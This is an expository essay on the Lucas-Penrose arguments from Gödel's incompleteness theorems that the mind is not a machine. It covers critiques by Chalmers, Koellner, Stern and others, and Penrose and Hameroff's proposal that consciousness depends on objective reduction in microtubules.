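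But in this version Lucas learns that the machine is consistent by being told. If someone told the machine the same thing, it could also derive the Gödel sentence, because it can already prove the conditional. It would then be a slightly different machine, but Lucas has changed too, since he has learned something new. Also, a mechanist might not know whether the machine is consistent, and this would not show that the machine was a poor model of a mind.

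### Turing's reply about fallible machines

The objection is older than Lucas's paper. In 1941 the logician Emil Post wrote that once anyone has made a machine, people could prove a theorem that it does not prove, but he rejected the inference that man is not a machine.

Turing (1950) called the argument from Gödel's theorem the mathematical objection. He replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He did not think this settled the matter, because people do feel superior when they know that a machine must get a question wrong. But he pointed out that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that someone who beats one machine in this way has not beaten all machines at once, since another might be cleverer.

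Lucas had a fair answer to the last point. A mechanist claims that some single machine matches the mind, so Lucas would only have to beat whichever machine the mechanist names. The point about mistakes is harder to answer. In a 1947 lecture, quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

Another logician, Hartley Rogers, suggested a machine of this fallible kind. It would adopt unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as provisional axioms and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas replied that such a machine would still follow rules and therefore have a Gödel sentence. But Gödel's theorem in its usual form applies to systems whose theorems a Turing machine can list. A Turing machine may be unable to list the statements that Rogers's machine adopts and never drops,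 because no one can be sure at any stage which ones will survive. The machine might keep some false statements, as Lucas warned, but people might do that too.

Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, finds a further reply in letters Turing wrote around 1940. On this view, a mathematician who invents a new method of proof in effect becomes a different machine. Each stage of her life could then match some Turing machine even if no single machine matched them all, so an argument that she is not any one machine would not refute the view. The reply is weaker if a computer could also work out how she changes. One machine could then reproduce the whole series of stages, and Lucas could apply his argument to that machine, though he would still have to know that it was consistent.

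### Benacerraf and the machine nobody can identify

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that finding a system's Gödel sentence requires a good understanding of its rules. People understand Peano arithmetic well enough, but a system that captured all human reasoning about arithmetic might be far too complicated for them to understand. At most, then, Lucas has shown that either no formal system captures this reasoning or people cannot understand the one that does.

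Lucas answered that he could get help from other mathematicians and from computers, and that the mechanist had to say which machine he meant. But mechanism is only the claim that such a machine exists, so the mechanist could be right without being able to identify it.

The game also raises the question of how Lucas chooses his moves. Krajewski argues that every argument of this type leads to either a vicious circle or a contradiction. For example, suppose Lucas follows a fixed rule that tells him, for each machine, whether to assert its Gödel sentence. A machine could then list everything that follows from what he asserts. If the rule tells him to assert that machine's Gödel sentence, the machine will list it too. Only an inconsistent system can list its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas has contradicted himself. If the rule doesn't tell him to assert it, he fails to beat that machine.

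Lucas replied that he does not follow a rule. When the standard methods of constructing Gödel sentences run out, he said, people use ingenuity to invent new methods. Perhaps they do, but someone who already believes that human ingenuity goes beyond every rule does not need Gödel's theorem to conclude that people are not machines.

C. H. Whiteley had made a simpler reply in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Few people would conclude from this that Lucas has a different kind of mind from everyone else.

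### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorems than Lucas did. In a lecture on 26 December 1951 he argued that either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical truths that no human being could ever prove. Koellner restates the argument with three sets of sentences. F contains the sentences that a given formal system proves, K those that an idealised human mind could prove, and T those that are true. The derivation is short:

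1. Assume that an idealised mind proves only truths, so that everything in K is in T.
2. Suppose that some machine matches this mind. Then there is a formal system F* whose theorems are exactly the sentences in K.
3. By lines 1 and 2, F* proves only truths, so it is consistent.
4. Con(F*) is therefore true, but by the second incompleteness theorem F* does not prove it.
5. Since F* and K are the same, the idealised mind cannot prove Con(F*) either.
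6. Nor can it prove that Con(F*) is false, because it proves only truths.
7. So if some machine matches the mind, there is a truth that the mind can neither prove nor disprove.

Line 7 is equivalent to Gödel's conclusion, which philosophers call *Gödel's disjunction*. Both halves of it could be true.

Gödel believed the first half and rejected the second. He shared the mathematician David Hilbert's conviction that people can in principle settle every precise mathematical question. With that as an extra premise, it follows that the mind is not a machine, but Gödel knew that he hadn't proved it. Sieg (2006) notes in *On mind & Turing's machines* that Gödel also had to assume that the brain is a finite machine and that every finite machine is a Turing machine to reach his more striking claim that the mind is more than the brain. Penrose avoids this conclusion by denying that a Turing machine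 can do everything a brain does.

If Hilbert's conviction is wrong, the mind may be a machine. In 1972 Gödel wrote that people might discover by observation a machine equivalent to their mathematical intuition, though they could not prove that it was equivalent, or even that all its theorems about numbers were correct. This would limit how well people can understand themselves, but only narrowly. Neuroscientists could know how every part of the machine worked and have excellent evidence that it was reliable, but they could not prove mathematically that it was.

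### What Reinhardt and Carlson proved

A cleverer argument than Lucas's might still establish the first half of the disjunction. To find out, the logician William Reinhardt studied formal theories of what an idealised mind can prove. The one Koellner uses combines the axioms of PA and standard principles about truth with four assumptions about the idealised mind:

1. It can prove every truth of elementary logic.
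2. If it can prove P, and can prove that P implies Q, it can prove Q.
3. Everything it can prove is true.
4. If it can prove P, it can prove that it can prove P.

No real person is like this. Most truths of logic have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, and people make mistakes. Koellner doubts that the idealisation is justified, but he grants it because it makes Lucas's task easier. If even such a powerful mind might be a machine, Lucas has not shown that human minds are not machines.

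Gödel's disjunction is provable in this theory. The results about mechanism are less favourable to Lucas:

| Claim | Consistent with the theory? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine matches the mind | Yes | Reinhardt |
| The mind can prove that some machine matches it | Yes | Timothy Carlson |
| There is a particular machine that the mind can prove matches it | No | Reinhardt |

The second and third claims are easy to confuse. Someone who runs a raffle may know that one ticket will win without knowing which. Similarly, an idealised mind might know that it was a machine but could not know which machine it was. Koellner suggests that Lucas and Penrose may have had a sound argument against the third claim and mistaken it for an argument against the first.

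The first claim is consistent with the theory, so no valid argument from these assumptions can refute it. Proving that the mind is not a machine requires a further assumption, such as the one Penrose made in a new argument in 1994.

Even a successful proof would be about an idealised mathematician with unlimited time. A real person produces only a finite number of statements in a lifetime, and some machine could produce the same ones. Lucas replied that the question is what a person could do, not what she happens to do. That definition is reasonable, but a thesis defined this way predicts little about how well computers will do at mathematics compared with actual people.

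### Artemov's proof of consistency within arithmetic

Lucas and his critics have generally agreed that a consistent machine cannot prove its own consistency. The logician Sergei Artemov disputes this in *Provability of Consistency* (November 2026), arguing that Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense Hilbert originally intended, which is that no finite sequence of formulas is a proof of a contradiction.

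The sentence Con(PA) expresses this as a single statement about all numbers. Artemov replaces it with an endless series of statements: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and so on. Logicians already knew that PA proves each of these separately. Artemov gives a uniform method for producing the proofs, and shows within PA that the method always works. Given a number that codes a proof *d* in PA, the method is as follows:

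1. Find a limit on how complex the formulas in *d* are.
2. Define truth for formulas up to that limit. It is impossible to define truth in PA for all its sentences at once, but possible for those up to any fixed level of complexity.
3. Show that every axiom used in *d* is true and that every step leads from truths to truths.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true, conclude that *d* does not prove it.

This is much like the proof of Con(PA) in second-order arithmetic, except that it deals with one proof at a time.

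Artemov's result is compatible with Gödel's theorem. PA proves that, for every number, *there is a proof in PA* that the number does not code a contradiction. Concluding that no number codes a contradiction requires the further assumption that whatever PA proves is true, and PA cannot prove this about itself in general. So Con(PA) remains unprovable in PA, as Artemov accepts. He argues that Con(PA) is a stronger statement than Hilbert's, because the axioms of PA also hold in unintended structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers". In some of these structures, such a number counts as the code of a contradiction, although it corresponds to no actual proof.

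The formal result is less impressive than it sounds, because a trivial method would also pass the test. This method checks whether the number codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the check supplies the required proof. If it does, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the number codes no such proof. PA can also prove that this method always works, but the method gives no reason to believe that PA is consistent. Artemov excludes the method by requiring a genuine mathematical argument behind the formal one. He points out that Gödel's approach also relies on judgement, since someone has to decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency better than certain contrived sentences that PA can prove. He is right, but this means that the reason to believe PA is consistent comes from the argument about truth, not from PA's ability to formalise it.

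Artemov concludes that his work undercuts Lucas and Penrose, because a machine may be able to verify its own consistency. Whether his work does so depends on what consistency means. If it means Hilbert's infinite series of statements, PA can verify its own consistency, and a person has no advantage in this respect. If it means the single sentence Con(F), as logicians usually define it, there is still a sentence that the machine cannot prove. Lucas needs only one such sentence, but he would also have to explain how a person could know that it was true.

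## Penrose's second argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's 1989 argument, like Lucas's, works only if people can know that a system capturing all their own reasoning is consistent. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to answer this objection in two ways.

Penrose first argued that if a formal system F captures human reasoning, people could see that F is sound. They should be able to see that its axioms are true, and they would hardly rely on rules of inference they found dubious. Chalmers replied that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs yes or no. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules with the same output, but one of the rules may be about as complicated as the original program. Nobody could tell by examining such a rule that it was valid, even if their own brains relied on it.

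Penrose's second argument does not require anyone to examine F. It comes at the end of a long chapter, summarised in a dialogue with a robot mathematician, and most readers missed it. The journal Psyche published nine commentaries on the book, and Penrose (1996) was surprised that only Chalmers discussed this argument, which Penrose considered the book's central new one.

### The argument step by step

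Penrose uses "I am F" as shorthand for "F captures every method of mathematical proof open to human beings". F′ is the system F with "I am F" added as an axiom. A mathematician who is shown a formal system F can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I am F.
2. Human methods of proof lead only to truths, so F is sound.
3. "I am F" is true by supposition, and adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound. So F′ is sound too.
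4. By Gödel's theorem, G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. I have now proved a conditional statement: "if I am F, then G(F′) is true".
6. If I am F, then F can prove whatever I can prove, including this conditional.
7. F′ can prove the conditional too, and it has "I am F" as an axiom. So F′ proves G(F′).
8. Steps 4 and 7 contradict each other, so I am not F.

The same reasoning applies to any other formal system, so Penrose concluded that no machine captures human mathematical understanding.

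Lucas needed to know independently that F was consistent. In Penrose's second argument, F's consistency follows from the supposition "I am F" and the mathematician's trust in human proof, so it doesn't matter if F is too complicated for her to understand. The argument also needs the extra axiom, because with F alone she could prove only "if I am F, then G(F) is true". F could prove that too without contradiction, because F cannot establish that she is F. Chalmers thought the argument was free of the obvious flaws in earlier versions.

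Chalmers's summary began with the stronger assumption "I *know* that I am F". Deriving a contradiction from that assumption shows only that nobody can know that they are F. Chalmers thought even this would threaten AI, because it seemed to rule out discovering from evidence which system we are. Penrose answered that his argument assumes only "I am F", so it rules out being F whether or not anyone could find out.

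This distinction matters because Reinhardt had already proved something close to the weaker conclusion, that an idealised mind cannot prove that any particular machine matches it. That result is compatible with mechanism. The weaker conclusion also threatens AI less than Chalmers suggested. The contradiction arises only for someone who can prove "I am F" mathematically, so it does not arise for someone who believes it on evidence from neuroscience.

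### A contradiction that does not need a computer

Chalmers's main objection developed a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, another of the commentators. It concerns any reasoner that can do elementary arithmetic. "Believe" here means to accept something with the certainty of a mathematical proof. Chalmers assumed that the reasoner has four powers:

- If it can assert a statement, it can assert that it believes that statement.
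- It knows that if it believes P, and believes that P implies Q, it believes Q.
- It knows that whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it.
- It can assert that it does not believe a contradiction.

Gödel's method supplies a sentence, S, that amounts to "I do not believe S". The reasoner can now argue:

1. Suppose I believed S. I know what S says, so I would believe that I do not believe S.
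2. I would also believe that I do believe S, by the third power.
3. So if I believed S, I would believe a contradiction.
4. But I do not believe a contradiction, so I do not believe S.
5. That is exactly what S says. I have therefore proved S, so I believe it.
6. Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other.

This contradiction doesn't depend on the reasoner being a computer. A reasoner with an immaterial soul, or a brain that uses noncomputable physics, would still contradict itself. Chalmers argued that Penrose relies on all four powers, at least implicitly. If so, his premises are contradictory even without supposing "I am F". Contradictory premises imply everything, so the fact that they imply "I am not F" is no reason to believe it.

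Chalmers traced the problem to the fourth power. He argued that people may be consistent but cannot be certain of it in the way they are certain of a theorem. Krajewski draws much the same conclusion from Gödel's work, that we cannot prove that we are consistent. A mathematician can still trust her methods because they have worked for centuries, much as an engineer trusts a well-tested kind of bridge.

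### Penrose's restriction to computations that never stop

Penrose thought that mathematicians can probably trust their own methods, since the point of a proof is to produce belief. But he accepted that a reasoner gets into trouble if it may make claims about anything at all. He compared this with set theory, where mathematicians can safely reason about sets of sets but not about the set of all sets. To avoid the problem, he considered only claims that a particular computation never stops. Goldbach's conjecture is one such claim. So is every Gödel sentence G(F), because it means that a search for its proof in F would never succeed.

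Penrose imagined a reasoner that asserts all the true claims of this kind and no false ones, which no computer could do. It can also privately, and correctly, believe that everything it asserts is true. Because the reasoner is not a computer, "I do not believe S" is not a claim about a computation, so the reasoner is not allowed to assert S and Chalmers's contradiction does not arise.

The example shows that a reasoner can trust its own assertions without contradiction, but Penrose's argument against machines needs more. In step 5 the mathematician proves "if I am F, then G(F′) is true". G(F′) is a claim that a computation never stops, but the conditional also contains "I am F", which is about what human beings can prove. If F contains only claims about computations, it does not contain the conditional. F′ therefore cannot derive G(F′) from "I am F", and step 7 fails.

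Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, reconstructs the argument line by line and finds that even a looser restriction, to all arithmetical statements, makes two steps unsound. The first treats the conditional as something people can prove. The second infers the soundness of F′ from the soundness of F. F′ proves an arithmetical statement whenever F proves that the statement follows from "I am F". The second step fails because F could be right about arithmetic but wrong about what follows from "I am F".

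Penrose could restore the conditional, but his premise that human proof leads only to truths would then have to cover statements about human proof, and it might again cover sentences like "I do not believe S". He would need a rule that excludes those sentences but keeps his conditional. A machine would also have to be able to apply the rule, because the argument starts by supposing that the mathematician is a machine. Stern found no such rule and thinks one is unlikely to be found. Penrose also suggested repeating the argument for more complex classes of statement, but Stern points out that the same problem would recur at each level.

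### Koellner's test of Gödel's hope

Penrose wrote in his reply that he would like a professional logician to comment on these questions, and several did. Per Lindström argued in 2001 that the argument was inconclusive. Stewart Shapiro argued in 2003 that it seems to rely on unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which would make its premises inconsistent. He added that the usual ways of restricting these notions either invalidate Penrose's reasoning or assume things that a mechanist can reject.

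An unrestricted concept of truth leads to paradox even in arguments that don't mention minds. The standard example is the *liar sentence*, "this sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it isn't and untrue if it is. Gödel knew of similar paradoxes about provability, and he expected that resolving them would give a clear proof that the mind is not a machine.

*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner 2018) tests this hope with a formal theory called DTK. DTK extends a theory of truth by the logician Solomon Feferman, in which some sentences are *determinate*, meaning either true or false, and others are not. All arithmetical sentences are determinate, but the liar sentence is not. *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (Corradini and Galvan 2024) explains that DTK avoids the paradoxes by letting someone who has proved a sentence in it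 call that sentence true, or known, only if the sentence is determinate.

DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, which states that either the idealised mind is not a machine or there are mathematical truths it cannot prove. But Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. The sentence "I am F" refers to everything people can prove, including sentences about truth and proof, and it is not determinate. A mathematician who supposes "I am F" therefore cannot call it true, as step 3 requires, or claim to know the conditional in step 5.

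Koellner also proved that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction, assuming that DTK proves no false arithmetical statements. Stronger assumptions about what an idealised mind can prove don't change this, and he gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would either. These reasons are not a proof, because nobody can survey every possible theory of truth. But Gödel's hope has failed for at least one attractive way of resolving the paradoxes.

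### Corradini and Galvan's partial defence

In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, Corradini and Galvan (2022) try to rescue part of the argument within DTK. They interpret "I am F" as "F proves exactly the arithmetical statements that people can prove". This claim is determinate, and they argue that the two steps Koellner rejected are legitimate under this interpretation.

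The resulting conclusion is weaker than Penrose's. The conditional in step 5 is about what people can prove, so it is not a statement of arithmetic, and F could match people in arithmetic without being able to prove the conditional. Corradini and Galvan conclude that if a formal system matches people in arithmetic, people can know at least one truth outside arithmetic that the system cannot prove. They take this as evidence that minds and machines differ. But Penrose wanted to show that people can establish arithmetical truths that a given machine cannot, and their conclusion concerns a machine that can establish every arithmetical truth that people can.

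Corradini and Galvan (2024) allow that a machine might even surpass people in arithmetic, but claim that people could not then know that the machine was consistent. Their claim is too strong as stated, because their proof assumes that a consistent system proves only true arithmetical statements. Feferman had pointed out in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) that consistency guarantees this only for statements that a particular computation never stops.

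A counterexample is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". By Gödel's second theorem, this system is consistent if Peano arithmetic is, so anyone who knows that Peano arithmetic is consistent can know that this system is too. Yet it proves a false statement, which nobody can know. Replacing "consistent" with "sound" repairs the claim: if a machine proves arithmetical statements that people cannot know, people cannot know that everything it proves in arithmetic is true.

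### A proof that works for the wrong reason

Another theory of truth does yield a proof that the mind is not a machine. Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?*, uses a theory known as KF, which the philosopher Tim Maudlin has defended as the right answer to the liar paradox. In KF, "A or B" is true only if A is true or B is true. Let L be the liar sentence, "L is not true". The proof is short:

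1. Suppose that some formal system with classical logic proves exactly what people can prove.
2. Everything people can prove is true, so everything this system proves is true.
3. Classical logic includes "L or not L", so the system proves it, and it is true.
4. So either L is true or "not L" is true.
5. If L is true, then it is not true, because that is what it says. If "not L" is true, then L is true after all, which leads to the same contradiction.
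6. So no such system exists.

Stern does not think this proof is a good reason to believe its conclusion. KF proves "L or not L" and also proves that this sentence is not true. By KF's own standard, then, every system with classical logic proves something untrue. The proof assumes that people never do this, so it follows directly that they differ from all such systems. It requires the machine to accept "L or not L" but does not require people to, and it does not apply to a machine that uses a weaker logic. KF also proves the sentence "the mind is not a machine" but can't prove that the sentence is true.

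The proof differs from Penrose's, which Stern thinks nobody can repair. Stern stated the premises using an explicit notion of truth, but the principles about truth that Penrose's steps require still contradicted one another.

### How mathematicians find proofs

Feferman considered it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer, but he wrote that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction. He found several technical errors in the book, including a confusion between ordinary consistency and a stronger kind. Penrose accepted the corrections, and both men thought that the main argument did not depend on the errors.

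Feferman's more interesting objection is that a formal system is a poor model of how mathematicians work. To find out whether F proves a statement, a machine can generate all the proofs in F one after another and check whether any ends with that statement. Feferman thought it ridiculous to suppose that mathematicians do anything like this. They find proofs through rules of thumb, insight and inspiration, drawing on what they already know. Only a finished proof can be checked mechanically, and only in principle. He agreed with Penrose that finding a proof takes understanding, which he thought machines could not have.

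Feferman's description of mathematicians is convincing, but it does not distinguish them from machines in general. Few useful programs work by listing every proof in a fixed system. A program can also follow rules of thumb, learn from earlier successes and check a promising guess afterwards. Chalmers similarly noted that artificial neural networks do not break down into axioms and rules of inference. Mechanism is only about which statements are eventually produced, so Feferman's observation does not count against it.

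Feferman also questioned Penrose's claim that people recognise a system as sound by understanding what it is about and seeing that its axioms are true. He said that logicians can instead prove that the system is consistent if another, more trustworthy one is. He reported that all the mathematics used in science apparently fits into a system that logicians can reduce to Peano arithmetic in this way. Confidence in that mathematics therefore doesn't require special insight into infinite sets, and a computer could check the reductions.

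### What is left of the argument

Penrose wrote in 1996 that his real reason for doubting that computation could explain the mind was the simpler argument from Gödel's theorem, not the second one. In *Shadows of the Mind* he concluded from the simpler argument that mathematicians do not establish truths by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this conclusion, and Koellner's earlier paper proves a formal version of it. But mathematicians might still be using a sound algorithm whose soundness they cannot prove, a possibility that the second argument was supposed to exclude but does not.

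*The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses* (Avron, 2020) argues that terms such as "the human mind" are so vague in this debate that the claims, including the interesting versions of Gödel's disjunction, are either practically meaningless or obviously false. Feferman quoted the logician George Boolos, who similarly found it far from obvious what it would mean for someone's mind to be a Turing machine.

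If we accept the idealisation, the logic supports two limits on self-knowledge. A consistent reasoner with Chalmers's first three powers cannot prove its own consistency, and an idealised mind that is a machine cannot prove which machine it is. The first limit would apply equally to a mind that no computer could imitate, so it gives no reason to think that computers cannot imitate human minds. The second limit assumes that the mind is a machine, so it leaves open whether human minds are machines.

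## Penrose's proposal that consciousness needs new physics

Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that mathematicians can do something no computer can. Brains are physical objects, so if he is right, some process in mathematicians' brains must be impossible to simulate on a computer. Known physics seems to contain no such process, so Penrose predicted a new one and suggested where physicists should look for it. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he also proposed which part of the neuron uses it.

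### The steps from logic to physics

The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Human mathematical understanding achieves things that no computation can.
2. Understanding requires consciousness, and both depend on physical processes in the brain.
3. A computer can simulate everything that known physics describes, at least with the help of random numbers.
4. So the conscious brain uses physics that nobody has discovered, and this physics is noncomputable.
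5. The most important gap in known physics at the relevant scale is the collapse of quantum states, so the missing process is probably there.
6. Neurons must therefore contain structures that protect quantum states until they collapse, and microtubules are the best candidates.

The claim that understanding is noncomputable comes from the Gödel arguments, and without them there is little reason to think that the brain uses noncomputable physics. Penrose argues separately for his claim about quantum collapse, and in his 1996 reply to critics he wrote that physicists need a new theory of collapse whether or not it has anything to do with minds. He could therefore be right about collapse and wrong about consciousness. Whether microtubules protect quantum states is a separate question that biologists can investigate without taking a view on the Gödel arguments.

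Penrose also gave a reason for step 4 that does not involve Gödel. Newton's laws cannot explain even why atoms are stable, which takes quantum theory. He suggested that if something so basic depends on the exact laws of physics, consciousness might too. It may, but that would not make it noncomputable. Chemistry also depends on quantum theory, and chemists simulate molecules on ordinary computers.

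The Gödel argument would also require the new physics to do more than make the brain noncomputable. Turing described an *oracle machine*, a computer that can consult a black box which always correctly reports whether a given program will stop. A brain containing such a box would be noncomputable. But no oracle machine can settle every question about whether machines of its own kind stop, so Gödel's reasoning applies to these machines too. Penrose accepted that his argument would rule them out as models of the mind, along with a long series of more powerful machines. He concluded that understanding is very mysterious. A critic could equally conclude that the argument is faulty, since it seems to rule out almost any precise description of what a mind can do.

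### Objective reduction

Quantum theory has two rules for how things change. Between measurements, a particle follows the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic and can put the particle in a *superposition* of being in two places. When somebody measures its position, they find it in only one place, at random, with probabilities that the theory gives precisely. Physicists call this change the collapse, or reduction, of the quantum state. The theory does not define what counts as a measurement, and the Schrödinger equation alone never produces a collapse. Some physicists conclude that every outcome happens, each in its own branch of the world. Penrose thinks that collapse is a real event and that present theory leaves out its cause.

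He believes the cause involves gravity. In Einstein's theory, mass curves space and time, so an object in a superposition of two places should put space-time into a superposition of two shapes. Penrose argued that there is then no single standard for the passage of time. He concluded that the superposition is unstable, rather like a radioactive nucleus, and settles into one of the alternatives by itself. He calls this *objective reduction*. The typical time it takes is

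*t* ≈ *ħ*/*E*<sub>G</sub>

where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. *E*<sub>G</sub> measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ. For a solid object in two places, it is the energy needed to pull two copies of the object apart against their mutual gravity, starting from complete overlap. The general formula, which Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, set out, is

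*E*<sub>G</sub> = (*G*/2) ∬ Δ*ρ*(*r*) Δ*ρ*(*r*′) / |*r* − *r*′| d³*r* d³*r*′

*G* is Newton's gravitational constant, and Δ*ρ*(*r*) is the density at the point *r* in one arrangement minus the density there in the other. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi derived the same collapse time by a different method in the 1980s.

An electron's *E*<sub>G</sub> is so small that its superposition could outlast the present age of the universe, whereas the superposition of a grain of sand in two clearly separate places would collapse in far less than a microsecond. Penrose and Hameroff first proposed collapse times of about 25 milliseconds in the brain, to match a rhythm of 40 cycles a second in its electrical activity. This requires an *E*<sub>G</sub> of 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> ÷ 0.025, or about 4 × 10<sup>−33</sup> joules, roughly a trillionth of a single molecule's thermal energy at body temperature.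 Penrose thinks gravity matters because it changes the rules of quantum theory, not because it moves anything in a neuron, which a gravitational force this weak could not do.

### Why random collapse would not be enough

Even if objective reduction happens, it may not be noncomputable. In Diósi's theory, the outcome of each collapse is purely random. A computer connected to a source of random numbers could reproduce such collapses statistically, so a brain that relied on them would have no advantage over the computer, and the randomness would not help a mathematician see that a Gödel sentence is true.

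Penrose must therefore also conjecture that the selection of one state from the superposition is not really random and that no computation can reproduce it. In 1996 he said he expected the noncomputability to lie mainly in which state is selected, and less in when the selection happens. He called his reasons "admittedly far from conclusive".

The choices would also have to be useful. A noncomputable choice unrelated to a mathematician's problem would help her no more than a coin toss, so the collapses in her brain would have to favour outcomes connected with mathematical truth. Nobody has proposed a law of physics that would make them do this.

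### The search for radiation from collapse

Diósi went further than Penrose and worked out how collapse would affect the motion of particles. In his theory, random collapses constantly jostle all matter, including atomic nuclei. Charged particles give off radiation when jostled, so ordinary matter should glow extremely faintly.

Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, including Diósi, searched for this glow in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock above blocks almost all cosmic rays (*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, 2021). They shielded a germanium detector with copper and lead and recorded for about 62 days. In the energy range they analysed, they counted 576 events, compared with 506 expected from known radioactivity. They did not consider the difference convincing evidence of collapse.

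The predicted radiation is proportional to 1/*R*<sub>0</sub><sup>3</sup>, where *R*<sub>0</sub> is the distance over which the theory smears out each particle's mass, so a smaller *R*<sub>0</sub> means much more radiation. Some smearing is necessary, because a particle at a single point would have an infinite *E*<sub>G</sub> and collapse instantly. Penrose's ideas suggest a natural value for *R*<sub>0</sub>, the typical distance that a nucleus strays from its average position, which is about 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> metres in the cooled germanium. The experiment showed that *R*<sub>0</sub> must be at least eleven times as large. With Penrose's value, the detector would have registered about 140,000 extra events.

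In 2022 the Majorana Demonstrator, another germanium experiment, raised the minimum from 5.4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> to about 8.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> metres. In 2026 XENONnT, a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon, raised it to 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, about 90 times Penrose's value.

These results exclude Diósi's theory of collapse combined with Penrose's choice of length, which Donadi and colleagues called the "natural parameter-free version". They do not exclude Diósi's theory with a larger *R*<sub>0</sub>, or a modified theory in which the jostling lacks high frequencies. Penrose's defence is that his version produces no radiation, and *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) accepts that it remains plausible for this reason. Curceanu and colleagues agree that his formula predicts no radiation by itself. But this is because Penrose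 has proposed only how long a superposition should last, without equations for how it collapses, so these experiments could not rule his version out.

A direct test would put an object into a superposition and check whether it collapses in the time Penrose predicts. Penrose and three colleagues proposed doing this with a tiny mirror, but nobody has yet isolated one well enough from heat and other disturbances. Observing the predicted collapse would be a major discovery in physics, but it would not show that the outcomes are noncomputable or that brains use them.

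### Microtubules and Orch OR

Hameroff suggested microtubules as the place in the brain where objective reduction might matter. These are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide, which help cells keep their shape and serve as tracks for moving materials around. Their walls usually consist of 13 columns of a protein called *tubulin*. The theory that he and Penrose developed in the 1990s is called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. In its original form it runs as follows:

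1. A tubulin molecule can switch between two shapes, and it can also be in a superposition of both.
2. Tubulins in many neurons join in one large superposition, which acts as a quantum computer.
3. Signals from synapses and proteins attached to the microtubules influence how the superposition develops. This is the "orchestration".
4. When the superposition has lasted for *ħ*/*E*<sub>G</sub>, it collapses, and nature makes a noncomputable choice of shape for every tubulin involved.
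5. The collapse is a moment of conscious experience, and the chosen shapes affect synapses and so behaviour.

*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that a collapse every 25 milliseconds would require about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> tubulins, about the number in a few thousand neurons. In this calculation, the collapse time is inversely proportional to the number of tubulins, so one tubulin would take about 16 years to collapse. Since 2014 the theory has also allowed collapses after 10<sup>−7</sup> seconds. A superposition that brief is easier to protect, but it needs about 10<sup>15</sup> tubulins, 50,000 times as many. The theory's supporters must also explain how ten million collapses a second produce experiences that take several tenths of a second. They suggest that fast oscillations combine into slower ones, as two slightly mistuned strings produce a slow beat.

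Biologists have objected that liver cells also contain microtubules, yet nobody thinks livers are conscious. Penrose replied that microtubules in neurons are more stable than those in other cells and lie parallel to one another. Critics also pointed to colchicine, a gout drug that breaks down microtubules without making patients unconscious. Penrose answered that little of the drug reaches the brain and that most microtubules in neurons resist it. Animals that receive it directly in the brain do develop a kind of dementia, but this does not clearly show that they lose consciousness.

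Penrose acknowledged a more technical problem. Researchers had done calculations that supported information processing in microtubules, but they assumed that the tubulin was arranged in a pattern called the A-lattice. There was evidence that many microtubules, perhaps most, have a different arrangement, the B-lattice, which the same researchers thought could not support such processing.

In 2009 the chemists Laura McKemmish, Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues argued that tubulin lacks the ability to switch quickly and reversibly between two shapes, which the theory requires. Its known change of shape accompanies the breakdown of GTP, a molecule that supplies energy, and does not work like a fast switch. More recent versions of Orch OR rely on oscillating electric charges inside tubulin instead of large changes of shape. This avoids the objection, but objective reduction depends on mass and electrons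 have very little, so supporters have to assume that the much heavier atomic nuclei shift as well.

### How long a superposition could last in the brain

A superposition lasts only while its alternatives affect their surroundings in the same way. If a speck of dust in water is in two places at once, the first water molecule to hit it will fly off differently depending on where the speck is, which for all practical purposes ends the superposition. This process is called *decoherence*. Orch OR requires the microtubules to reach objective reduction before decoherence destroys their superposition.

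In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Tegmark (1999) calculated that superpositions in the brain would not last nearly as long as Penrose's proposal requires. He considered a kink, a boundary between stretches of microtubule with opposite electrical polarity, in a superposition of two positions at least 24 nanometres apart. The kink has a charge about a thousand times an electron's, so it would pull differently on a nearby ion in each position. The nearest ion alone would destroy the superposition in about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have about a million sodium ions in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell, and he calculated that this would last around 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds.

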